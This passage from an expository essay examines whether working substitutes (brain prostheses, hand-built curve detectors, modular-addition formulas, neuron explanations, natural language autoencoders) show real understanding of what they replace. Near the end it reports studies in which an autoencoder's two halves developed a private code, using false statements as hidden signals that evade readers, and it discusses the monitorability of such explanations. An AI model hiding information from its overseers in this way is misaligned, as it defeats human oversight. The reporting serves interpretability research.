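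Roeder and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2022 paper, partly because of two patients with repeated milder injuries and normal memory. These patients' recognition improved by 12.5% with the right category's pattern and by 13.6% with a wrong one. The similar improvements suggest that the pattern's content was not the cause, although two patients are very little evidence.

The results with random patterns are the best evidence against this explanation. If any slow, sparse stimulation were enough, random patterns should have improved recognition. In the 2022 study, they left recognition about the same in patients without a head injury and lowered it in those with one. The 2024 study used random stimulation in five patients, and recognition fell. In the earlier rat experiments, scrambled pulses did not help the rats either.

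So slow pulses alone are probably not enough. But a regular theta rhythm might be, because a random pattern could be slow and still lack that rhythm. A better control would keep the timing of every pulse in an effective pattern and shuffle which electrode delivers it. If the shuffled version worked as well as the original, the benefit would come from the rhythm and not from the model's predictions about individual neurons. Hampson has also been testing constant stimulation at 4 to 7 pulses a second, according to IEEE EMBS. This needs no model or decoder, so it would be a good comparison for both.

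Mo and colleagues place the human MIMO results in the third of their four tiers of evidence, which covers case series and unblinded studies with fewer than 50 patients. They note that the 2018 study had eight participants and reported no confidence interval for the improvement. They consider it a proof of concept whose generality "remains to be established" in larger groups, other tasks and other parts of the brain, and warn that people have read too much into small trials in this field. He, Chen and colleagues also call memory prostheses largely exploratory, because scientists still understand little about how human memory works.

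## What a working prosthesis proves about the brain

The hippocampal team could improve memory without knowing what CA1 does with its input, and philosophers of neuroscience disagree about what such a success shows. Datteri's *Simulation experiments in bionics* (2009) sets out conditions that a hybrid of brain and device must meet to support conclusions about the natural brain. Carl Craver argued in 2010 that a working prosthesis is no better than a simulation as evidence of how the brain does the job. Mazviita Chirimuuta replied to both in 2013. Their main examples are brain-computer interfaces, which use signals recorded from neurons to move a cursor or a robotic arm, but Chirimuuta notes that Craver reached the same conclusions about Berger's hippocampal prosthesis.

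### A lamprey balanced by a machine

Datteri's main example is a substitution test that Zelenin and colleagues ran on lampreys in 2000. When moving water tips a lamprey to one side, the fish rights itself with its tail and fins. Reticular neurons in the brainstem control this response through neurons in the spinal cord. The researchers had a simple hypothesis about how activity in the reticular neurons makes the body roll.

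Researchers fixed a lamprey to a motorised platform and cut the pathway from its reticular neurons to the spinal cord. They replaced the pathway with a device that read the activity of the reticular neurons and tilted the platform according to the rule they thought the pathway followed. When they tipped the platform, the reticular neurons responded, the device turned that response into a correction, and the hybrid kept its balance about as well as an intact lamprey. The researchers concluded that the natural pathway follows the rule they had built into the device.

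Datteri set three conditions for this kind of inference:

1. The interface must not disturb the rest of the animal in uncontrolled ways.

2. The hybrid and the natural system must be identical except for the replaced part.

3. The device must actually follow the rule that the hypothesis assigns to that part.

The requirement that nothing else differ rules out plasticity, which could hide an error in the hypothesis. Suppose the reticular neurons fire 10 extra spikes a second for each degree of tilt, and the natural pathway turns each extra spike into 0.1 degrees of correction. The correction is then 10 × 0.1 = 1 degree, which cancels the tilt. Now suppose researchers build a device that wrongly gives 0.05 degrees per spike. At first it corrects only half the tilt, and the hypothesis fails, as it should. But if the animal practises until its neurons fire 20 extra spikes, the correction is 20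 × 0.05 = 1 degree, and the hybrid balances perfectly even though the hypothesis is wrong by a factor of two.

Datteri (2016) points out in *The epistemic value of brain-machine systems for the study of the brain* that Zelenin and colleagues tested their hybrid straight after connecting it, with no training, so the lamprey had little chance to adapt.

The condition about the device's own rule is easier to overlook. The live cerebellar experiment by Herreros and colleagues did not meet this condition for one part of the theory, because the model's inhibition of the olive was not operating.

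Motor interfaces in mammals meet these standards poorly. Datteri wrote in 2009 that implants typically cause lasting changes in neurons' connections and activity, and that these changes may be hard to detect without a good model of the original circuit. He therefore wanted "crucial qualifications" added to the claim, made by Miguel Nicolelis and others, that interfaces offer a new way to investigate the brain.

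### Craver's three kinds of validity

Craver's argument does not depend on the brain having changed. It depends on separating three ways in which a model can match the thing it replaces:

- A model has affordance validity if it could take the part's place and the larger system would still do its job.
- It has phenomenal validity if its inputs and outputs are relevantly similar to those of the part.
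- It has mechanistic validity if its components, their activities and their organisation are relevantly similar too.

A prosthesis that works has affordance validity by definition. Craver argues that we cannot infer either of the others from it.

He treats the robotic arm as a case without phenomenal validity. No motor interface he knew of used exactly the neurons the brain uses to move the natural arm, so the device's input differs from the arm's even when both reach the same target. Plasticity makes the difference larger, because the brain can learn to work with patterns of input and output that did not arise in evolution or normal development. It can therefore learn to operate a much wider range of devices than the range of natural arrangements.

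A device with the right inputs and outputs may still work by the wrong mechanism, because different mechanisms can do the same thing. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and the degeneracy of the pyloric circuit is a biological case of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might correspond to different brain states in different animals, or to electronic states in a machine. Craver gives the examples of a heart-lung machine, which does not work like a heart and lungs, and a runner's prosthetic legs, which do not work like natural legs.

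A working prosthesis proves that the device can use something in the brain. Craver thinks a prosthesis is no better than a model run only on a computer for learning how the brain itself works. By this reasoning, the evidence for the MIMO model's account of the hippocampal step from CA3 to CA1 is the match between predicted and recorded CA1 spikes. The rats' improved memory shows that stimulation helps, but it is weak evidence that the account is right.

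Craver contrasts basic neuroscientists, who want to explain how the brain works, with engineers, who want "maker's knowledge" of how to prevent disease, repair damage and restore function. Engineers can succeed without copying nature. Craver calls this "a blessing for engineers, and a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers", because a working prosthesis may not show how the brain does the same job.

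Chirimuuta notes that Craver makes a weak claim, that a prosthesis is on a par with other models as evidence about natural mechanisms, and a strong one, that a working prosthesis will probably reveal nothing about them. Multiple realisation supports the weak claim fairly well but doesn't establish the strong one, because a prosthesis's success may rule out many mechanisms even though it leaves several possible.

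### Ordinary experiments change the brain too

Chirimuuta objects that Datteri's plasticity condition would disqualify much neuroscience that involves no implant. In a typical vision experiment, the subject practises judging the contrast of black and white gratings until performance stops improving. This practice changes neurons in the visual cortex, including the size and organisation of the area of the scene to which each responds. Researchers usually start recording after the training, so they are studying a brain that training has already changed. There is also evidence that these neurons respond slightly differently to such artificial patterns than to natural scenes.

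Datteri could accept this consequence and say those experiments are flawed too. Chirimuuta replies that they are flawed only if neuroscience's sole aim is to describe one fixed circuit in detail. Many neuroscientists want to know something more general.

She does not claim that the devices copy the brain. Andrew Schwartz, whose monkeys learned to feed themselves marshmallows with a robotic arm, told a journalist that the electrodes need not be in exactly the right place because the brain is so plastic. "Our algorithm is not exactly what is going on in the brain," he said, adding that the monkey's brain adapts its signals to be closer to the algorithm. As in the lamprey calculation, the animal adapts, and here its adaptation improves the prosthesis. It also makes the monkey's skill poor evidence that the algorithm matches anything in a normal brain.

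Chirimuuta thinks such experiments can establish organisational validity. A model is organisationally valid if it captures the principles by which a system is organised, such as its rules of coding, even if it gets the individual neurons and connections wrong. These principles have to survive changes in the circuit, so an experiment that changes the circuit can be a good way to find them.

### What the motor cortex encodes

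Her leading example is a 2003 study in which Carmena and colleagues trained monkeys to control a cursor. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire most for movements in a particular direction, and the strength of this preference is called the neuron's tuning depth. A cell that fires 30 spikes a second for leftward movements and 10 for rightward ones has deeper tuning than a cell that fires 22 and 18.

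Some neuroscientists thought this tuning reflected the mechanics of the arm and proprioception (the body's sense of where its limbs are), while others thought it reflected more abstract goals, such as getting the cursor to a target.

The monkeys began by moving the cursor with a hand-held pole while the researchers fitted a linear model that predicted the movements from the neurons. Then the researchers disconnected the pole and let the model's predictions move the cursor. Datteri describes what happened to the tuning, which the researchers measured against the cursor's movements:

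- It weakened immediately, while the monkeys were still moving the pole.
- It weakened again when they stopped moving their arms.
- It then strengthened as they became more skilful, without returning to its original level.

If proprioception matters, performance should drop when the arms stop, and it did. But it had already dropped while the arms were still moving and sending the usual feedback, so arm movement cannot be the whole explanation. Performance later recovered even though proprioception carried no information about the cursor, which suggests the cortex was coming to represent the cursor or robotic arm from vision alone. Carmena and colleagues concluded that both views were partly right.

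Chirimuuta argues that the experimenters' question had nothing to do with which neuron connects to which, and that they used the plastic changes as evidence to answer it. An experiment that met Datteri's condition would have produced no such changes. She does not insist that the experimenters' answer was correct.

She finds further examples in the principles that Nicolelis and Lebedev listed in 2009: many brain areas jointly represent any given movement, different groups of neurons can produce the same behaviour (degeneracy), and a group's overall firing rate stays constant while the animal learns. All three could hold both before and after an implant has reorganised the cortex.

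### Is the unknown the part replaced, or the brain attached to it?

Datteri replied in 2016 that Chirimuuta had applied his condition to the wrong experiments. In the lamprey study, the researchers wanted to learn about the pathway they had replaced. They knew what the device did and inferred from the hybrid's success that the pathway did the same. In the second half of the monkey study, they instead wanted to learn about the brain attached to the device. The researchers already knew how well the device's rule fitted natural movements, and they watched how the neurons responded to it.

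Datteri compares drawing conclusions from these experiments to solving an equation. In the lamprey study, the replaced part is the unknown, so everything else has to stay fixed, and plasticity would undermine the inference. In the monkey study, the device is fixed and the brain is the unknown, and plasticity was part of what the researchers were investigating.

The same distinction resolves the objection about vision experiments. A researcher who records from a trained visual cortex is studying the tissue that changed. The condition does not apply because the researcher is not using a substitute's success to infer what a missing part did.

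This is a good reply, though it looks partly like a retreat. Chirimuuta had pointed out that the 2009 paper used motor interfaces as examples of systems that break the condition, and presented its framework as a general one for bionic research. But the narrower version of the condition is hard to fault, and it covers every substitution test, since such a test is meant to show whether someone has understood the part that was replaced. Researchers have given animals decoders with shuffled weights to see how the brain adapts. If an animal can master a decoder like that, its success with a carefully fitted one is weak evidence that the fit was right.

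The distinction also weakens one of Chirimuuta's examples. To support distributed coding, she cites the finding that accurate control of a robotic limb takes about 50 neurons, though she notes that other groups have managed with fewer. In the study by Carmena and colleagues, similar figures came from the first half, when the monkeys were using their own arms. According to Datteri, the model needed 33 to 56 cells from the primary motor area to predict all the movement measures well, and 16 to 19 from the supplementary motor area to predict only hand position and speed. At that stage the device was decoding neural activity and not yet replacing anything. The number of neurons a linear decoder needs may also differ from the number the brain uses.

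### How much of Craver's argument survives?

Datteri accepts Craver's logic but disputes how widely it applies. In the lamprey experiment, the device received input from the same neurons that drive the natural pathway, and the animal had no time to adapt. It was therefore reasonable to infer from the device's success that its inputs and outputs matched those of the natural pathway. Craver is right that affordance validity doesn't guarantee phenomenal validity, but an experimenter can sometimes rule out the ways a device could have the first without the second.

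Datteri also uses Craver's own definition of evidence as anything that narrows the range of possible mechanisms. If a substitute works, its mechanism remains a candidate, but if it fails, researchers have a reason to rule that mechanism out. His clearest example is a robot lobster that tracked smells by a rule its builders thought real lobsters might use. The robot repeatedly failed to match lobsters at finding the target, so the builders rejected the rule. *Robots and Bionic Systems as Experimental Platforms* (Datteri, 2021) discusses when robots and hybrids can yield genuine knowledge about animals.

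Craver could answer that none of this needs a prosthesis, since the robot lobster contained no living tissue and a failed simulation can also rule out a model. That is true, but simulating a whole animal requires a model of everything around the part being tested, and for most brain regions nobody has one. A hybrid avoids this problem by using the living system itself, including the features that researchers don't know about. This seems to be a real advantage over simulation, but it lasts only until the brain starts to adapt. After that, the experimenter is again testing the model in surroundings that nobody understands.

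Craver could reply to Chirimuuta that his definition of mechanistic validity already includes organisation, so organisational validity might look like part of it under a new name. Chirimuuta answers that organisation deserves separate assessment because a model can be right about organisation and wrong about parts. She adds that leaving out anatomical detail can make a principle easier to see, whereas Craver tends to treat omissions as shortcomings.

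A harder problem is that researchers can't show that a coding rule holds both with and without an implant unless they also study brains without implants. Chirimuuta herself says that non-bionic research had confirmed most of the principles on Nicolelis and Lebedev's list and that others remained controversial. So Craver can say that the interface suggested the principle but ordinary recordings established it. Chirimuuta's best answer is that an interface lets researchers change the rule connecting neurons to movement and then watch what the cortex does, which they can hardly do with a natural arm. This probably does make the interface a better tool than a simulation for studying how the motor cortex adapts.

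She also has to assume that the implant has not made the brain work in a radically new way. This amounts to Datteri's other two conditions, which she accepts. She concedes that there may in principle be a grey area between normal plasticity and gross disruption, but argues that motor interfaces fall outside it, since the changes they cause resemble those of learning any motor skill. Major brain injury is different, because other areas that operate in their own ways may take over the lost function.

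Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, has since emphasised simplification more. She argues that the brain's complexity leads scientists to use methods and models that drastically reduce it, and that anyone drawing philosophical conclusions from their results has to take this into account. This also applies to her earlier examples, because tuning depth reduces a neuron's behaviour to one number. A principle stated in terms of such measures might appear to hold after the circuit changes partly because the measure leaves out most of what changed.

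### The four substitutes

Craver's categories give a different verdict for each of the brain substitutes:

- **Lobster:** The electronic AB neuron had affordance validity because the rhythm returned, and phenomenal validity for the general pattern of bursting, but no mechanistic validity at the level of ion channels.
- **Retina:** The mouse encoder had impressive phenomenal validity, affordance validity that the researchers showed in living animals only for tracking stripes, and no claim to mechanistic validity.
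- **Cerebellum:** The program and the chip had affordance validity for a simple learned blink, limited phenomenal validity because many of the blinks came late, and a mechanistic validity that remains open because other learning rules might have passed.
- **Hippocampus:** The MIMO model had some phenomenal validity because its predicted spikes preserved the memory of the lever, only partial affordance validity because it never ran live in place of a disabled circuit, and no demonstrated mechanistic validity.

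The cases also differ in how well they guard against plasticity. The tests on removed retinas do so unusually well, because a fixed decoder cannot adjust to a bad substitute. Anaesthesia gave the cerebellar experiments some protection. The hippocampal experiments are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the lasting improvement in the repeatedly stimulated rats violates Datteri's condition.

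## Artificial neurons replaced by hand-written code or verbal descriptions

Plasticity weakens many of the brain experiments because the rest of the brain can adapt to a bad substitute. An artificial network cannot adapt in this way, since its weights stay the same unless someone retrains it. An exact copy of a neuron would not show that anyone understands it, so the clearest tests use substitutes that a person can read, such as a short program, a formula or a description in English.

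### Curve detectors built by hand

The network InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories. Nobody trained it to find curves, but one of its layers contains ten neurons that respond to them. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these neurons for *Curve Detectors* (2020). Each neuron fires most for curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover roughly the full circle of orientations. They respond to curves of many sizes and largely ignore colour, brightness and texture.

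That work describes what the neurons detect. To test whether they also understood how the neurons do this, the researchers built their own version, described in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). Chris Olah, one of the team, wrote a small Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The program follows a short plan in which the earliest neurons detect edges, the next layers join edges into lines and slight curves, and the last layer joins those into full curves.

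A simplified version of the last step shows how the weights work. Suppose a neuron should detect an arch, and it receives signals from line detectors at three neighbouring places:

- On the left, a rising line has a weight of 1 and a falling line −1.
- In the middle, a flat line has a weight of 1.
- On the right, a falling line has a weight of 1 and a rising line −1.

An arch gives a total of 3. A flat line gives 1, from the middle. A bowl, which falls, flattens and rises, gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the neuron turns into zero. The natural neurons behave similarly, responding weakly to some straight edges and not at all to curves that face the wrong way. The program detects curves at other orientations by rotating the same pattern of weights, so understanding one neuron is enough to understand the whole family.

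The researchers tested both sets of neurons on the same drawn curves. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of sizes and orientations.

This comparison tests prediction, and does not show how well InceptionV1 would recognise photographs if the hand-made neurons replaced its own. Measuring that would require three scores on the same photographs: with the network intact, with the curve neurons silenced, and with the hand-made neurons in their place. The hand-made neurons would probably recover only part of the accuracy lost by silencing the curve neurons, because they handle colours and textures less well than the natural ones, and these matter much more in photographs than in simple drawings. The match is still good evidence of understanding, because the team had to derive every weight from a rule they could state.

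### A network that adds by rotating

Some networks do tasks so simple that a formula can replace part of the network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The researchers found that the network treats each number as a point on a circle. The number a sits at the angle ωa, where

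ω = 2πk ÷ 113

and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. To add two numbers, the network combines their angles, but it has only the sines and cosines of those angles to work with. It therefore needs a way to get the sine and cosine of a sum from the sines and cosines of its parts.

Call the two angles x and y. Rotating the plane by x moves the point (1, 0) to (cos x, sin x), and the point (0, 1) to (−sin x, cos x). The point at angle y is cos y times (1, 0) plus sin y times (0, 1), so the rotation moves it to

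cos y (cos x, sin x) + sin y (−sin x, cos x)

But a point at angle y that turns by x must end up at angle x + y. Its coordinates are therefore

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network computes these products in its middle layers. It then gives every possible answer, c, a score:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

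A clock face, with 30 degrees to the hour, can illustrate the arithmetic for 8 + 6 modulo 12. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and the 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and its sine is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, while 3 scores 0.866 and 8 scores −1.

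With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are much harder to separate. At k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.998. The network therefore adds scores from several frequencies. At k = 40, the correct answer still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.61, so adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.39 for its neighbours.

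Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing particular frequencies from the network's calculations. Removing a frequency that the network relied on made its answers worse, and removing the others did no harm. The activations of most neurons in the network's middle layer also closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of the two inputs. When the researchers replaced those activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. This substitution is unusually clean because the formula is readable, it calculates the values as the network runs, and the neurons it replaces no longer contribute. Researchers can also test every possible sum, since there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769.

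### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks very similar to Nanda and colleagues' small transformer tend to add by a different method. They call this method the Pizza and the one Nanda and colleagues found the Clock.

In the Pizza, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the clock face, the average of the points for 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each line corresponds to one answer, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The distance of the midpoint from the centre is

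|cos(ω(a − b) ÷ 2)|

which is 0.866 for 8 and 6. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, it is zero. The midpoint is then the centre itself, which lies on every line and gives no information about the answer. Because 113 is odd, no two of its numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A single Pizza is therefore unreliable, and Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect ones in parallel. Whether a network ended up with the Clock or the Pizza depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. Small changes could tip it sharply from one to the other.

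The two algorithms show that a substitution test, even one that covers every input, can pass when the replacement uses a different method from the network. Suppose an engineer replaces a Pizza network's whole calculation with the Clock's formula. Every answer will still be correct, although the network never used that formula. A test on the intermediate values would expose the mistake, because the strength of the signal depends on the difference between the two numbers in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock. The lobster circuits posed the same problem, since very different conductances gave the same rhythm, but it is easier to deal with here because the researcher can read every intermediate value.

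Whether the two methods are different depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number by combining partial information about it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition identities outside this family of networks, in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

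### Explanations that shorten a proof

A larger network has too many possible inputs to test them all, but an explanation of how it works may make it possible to prove something about its behavior on every input. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding. Now suppose someone explains that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. One could then check that a larger number always attracts more attention than a smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This is far less work, but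 a proof based on these checks must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. It might guarantee an accuracy of only 90% for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

A compact proof is like a substitution test in which the simplified part goes into the proof rather than the running network. A good explanation makes the proof short and keeps the guaranteed accuracy close to the network's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the gap between guaranteed and real accuracy could measure faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of networks, credits the method with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs might also distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because a proof based on the wrong one would have to treat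 much of the network's real calculation as error and would probably guarantee very little accuracy.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If an explanation leaves an error of up to 0.1 in each of ten components, a proof must allow for all ten pushing the output the same way, for a total of 1. Independent errors of about 0.1 would usually partly cancel, for a total nearer 0.3. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will nearly always be right, but the proof cannot guarantee it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. They studied one-layer networks trained on a toy task, and learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks worked. For now, compact proofs are a strict way to test an explanation that someone already has.

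### One neuron, one sentence

No one has a formula for most neurons in a language model, so researchers have tried describing them in words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the process, using GPT-4 to explain an older and much smaller model, GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads some passages, with the neuron's activation marked at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation of what makes the neuron fire.

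2. GPT-4 then reads a new passage together with the explanation, but without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.

3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

The score is a correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real activations rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The team generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority scored poorly, and even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the explanations, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its first explanation.

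Correlation measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, so Bills and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones. They compared how much this changed the model's output with how much the output changed when they fixed the neuron at its average value. If fixing the neuron shifts the output by 10 units and substituting the predictions shifts it by only 4, the explanation has preserved 60% of the neuron's effect. This test can expose faults that a correlation misses. For example, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with activations of 10, 20 and 30, but without rescaling they would pass on only a tenth of the signal.

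*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested these explanations in two other ways. The first test was whether a neuron fires on text about the concept its explanation names, and only on such text. The second was whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with that concept, as it should if the neuron carries the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect of the kind the explanations implied.

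A sentence can therefore score highly under Bills and colleagues' method even if it predicts a neuron's strongest activations but misses most of the weaker ones, or if it describes something that merely tends to occur when the neuron fires. Neurons may also be the wrong thing to explain, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which no short sentence can cover, and the model may spread one concept over many neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the features found by sparse autoencoders are much easier to describe than neurons are.

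### Translating activations into text and back

In 2026 researchers began to translate a model's whole activation at a given token and layer, a list of thousands of numbers, into a few sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the best-known method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.

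The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance is 0.8 between the activations and their mean, and 0.2 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

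This tests a decoder by substitution. Experimenters can normally check a decoder against a known answer, such as which lever a rat pressed, but nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the NLA uses the description in place of the activation. Whatever the reconstructor recovers must come from the text or from what it has learned about activations in general, so a description that left out everything specific would score badly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, presents accurate reconstruction as the sign of a good explanation. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another, Oracle Lens, which can also turn its descriptions back into activations.

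A substitution test must also check the model's behavior with the reconstruction in place. A low squared error does not guarantee that the model would behave normally, because the missing quarter of the variance might contain something that affects its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a full test. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end the second with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description so that it was about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

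They also tried replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The Haiku result is impressive because the activation's direction came entirely from text that a person had edited, and the model's output matched the edit. The Opus result may mean that the reconstruction was too inaccurate, or that the plan to rhyme was also present at other tokens or layers. If the plan was present elsewhere, the experiment resembles silencing a mouse's PnC while the neighbouring nucleus goes on driving the startle reflex.

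### How a text can reconstruct well and still mislead

The central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description contains words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", along with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the apologetic words alone. Replacing the claim with a false one, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. Altering the activation and watching the model could tell the two claims apart, because they predict different behaviour.

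The rhyme experiment bears on this, because changing the words changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" picks out a different region of activation space, and that whether this region plays the role the description assigns to it is a separate question. They are right that the reconstruction score can't answer that question, but the rhyme experiment also intervened on the model, so it provides some of the evidence that the score can't.

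Their argument matters more if false claims rarely spoil the reconstruction, and Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found evidence of this in a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, since in a control the method detected a topic only 28% of the time when the activation did contain it. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text and very little on its details.

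Training does not reliably remove the false claims either. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns to write readable descriptions from another model's guesses about what the model under study might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. After the full training, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normally trained NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two scores as 0.68 and 0.70. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

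Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. More than three quarters of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the text the model had been reading or had no support in it. For a passage about a performer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but gave several wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". Still, the descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only the description, could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

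Some of these unsupported claims may still be accurate about the activation. If a model is predicting that a particular name will come next, a description could correctly mention that name even though it is not in the text. This explanation does not cover claims that the text contradicts. Better reconstruction did not make descriptions more truthful in either of two studies. Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved in the three open models they retrained, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their models.

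A description can also be informative without reducing reconstruction error. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west, each one unit from the centre. A description might narrow these down to east or west, but the reconstructor still has to make a single guess. If it guesses east, its squared error is 0 when it is right and 2² = 4 when the answer is west, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would have squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. Lek and colleagues therefore trained NLAs to capture the whole range of activations compatible with a description. This slowed the growth of false claims and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

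A description could mislead in a more troubling way if the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed a private code. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks. The verbalizer consistently stated something false, and the reconstructor learned to use the falsehood as a signal. A new reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output could use the true claims but not most of these signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their much larger NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the score. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because paraphrasing and translation preserve false claims.

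Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and advise readers to look for themes that recur over several tokens, distrust specific details, and confirm anything important by another method. The descriptions can pass tests that don't rely on reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but could not report when asked directly.

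Bazzani and Mossing also used these tests to measure the effects of longer training. All the scores improved early on, but later, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind an answer to a maths problem. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

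## Trained replacements for the layers of a language model

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few sentences, then tries to rebuild the activation from them. A sparse autoencoder uses a short list of active features instead of sentences. The list is harder to read, but researchers can trace features from layer to layer and use them to replace large parts of a running model.

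A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately using artificial neurons. Both add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Single MLP neurons are hard to describe, and the usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

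### Training the substitutes

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this spreading. Given a list of activations, x, it computes

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

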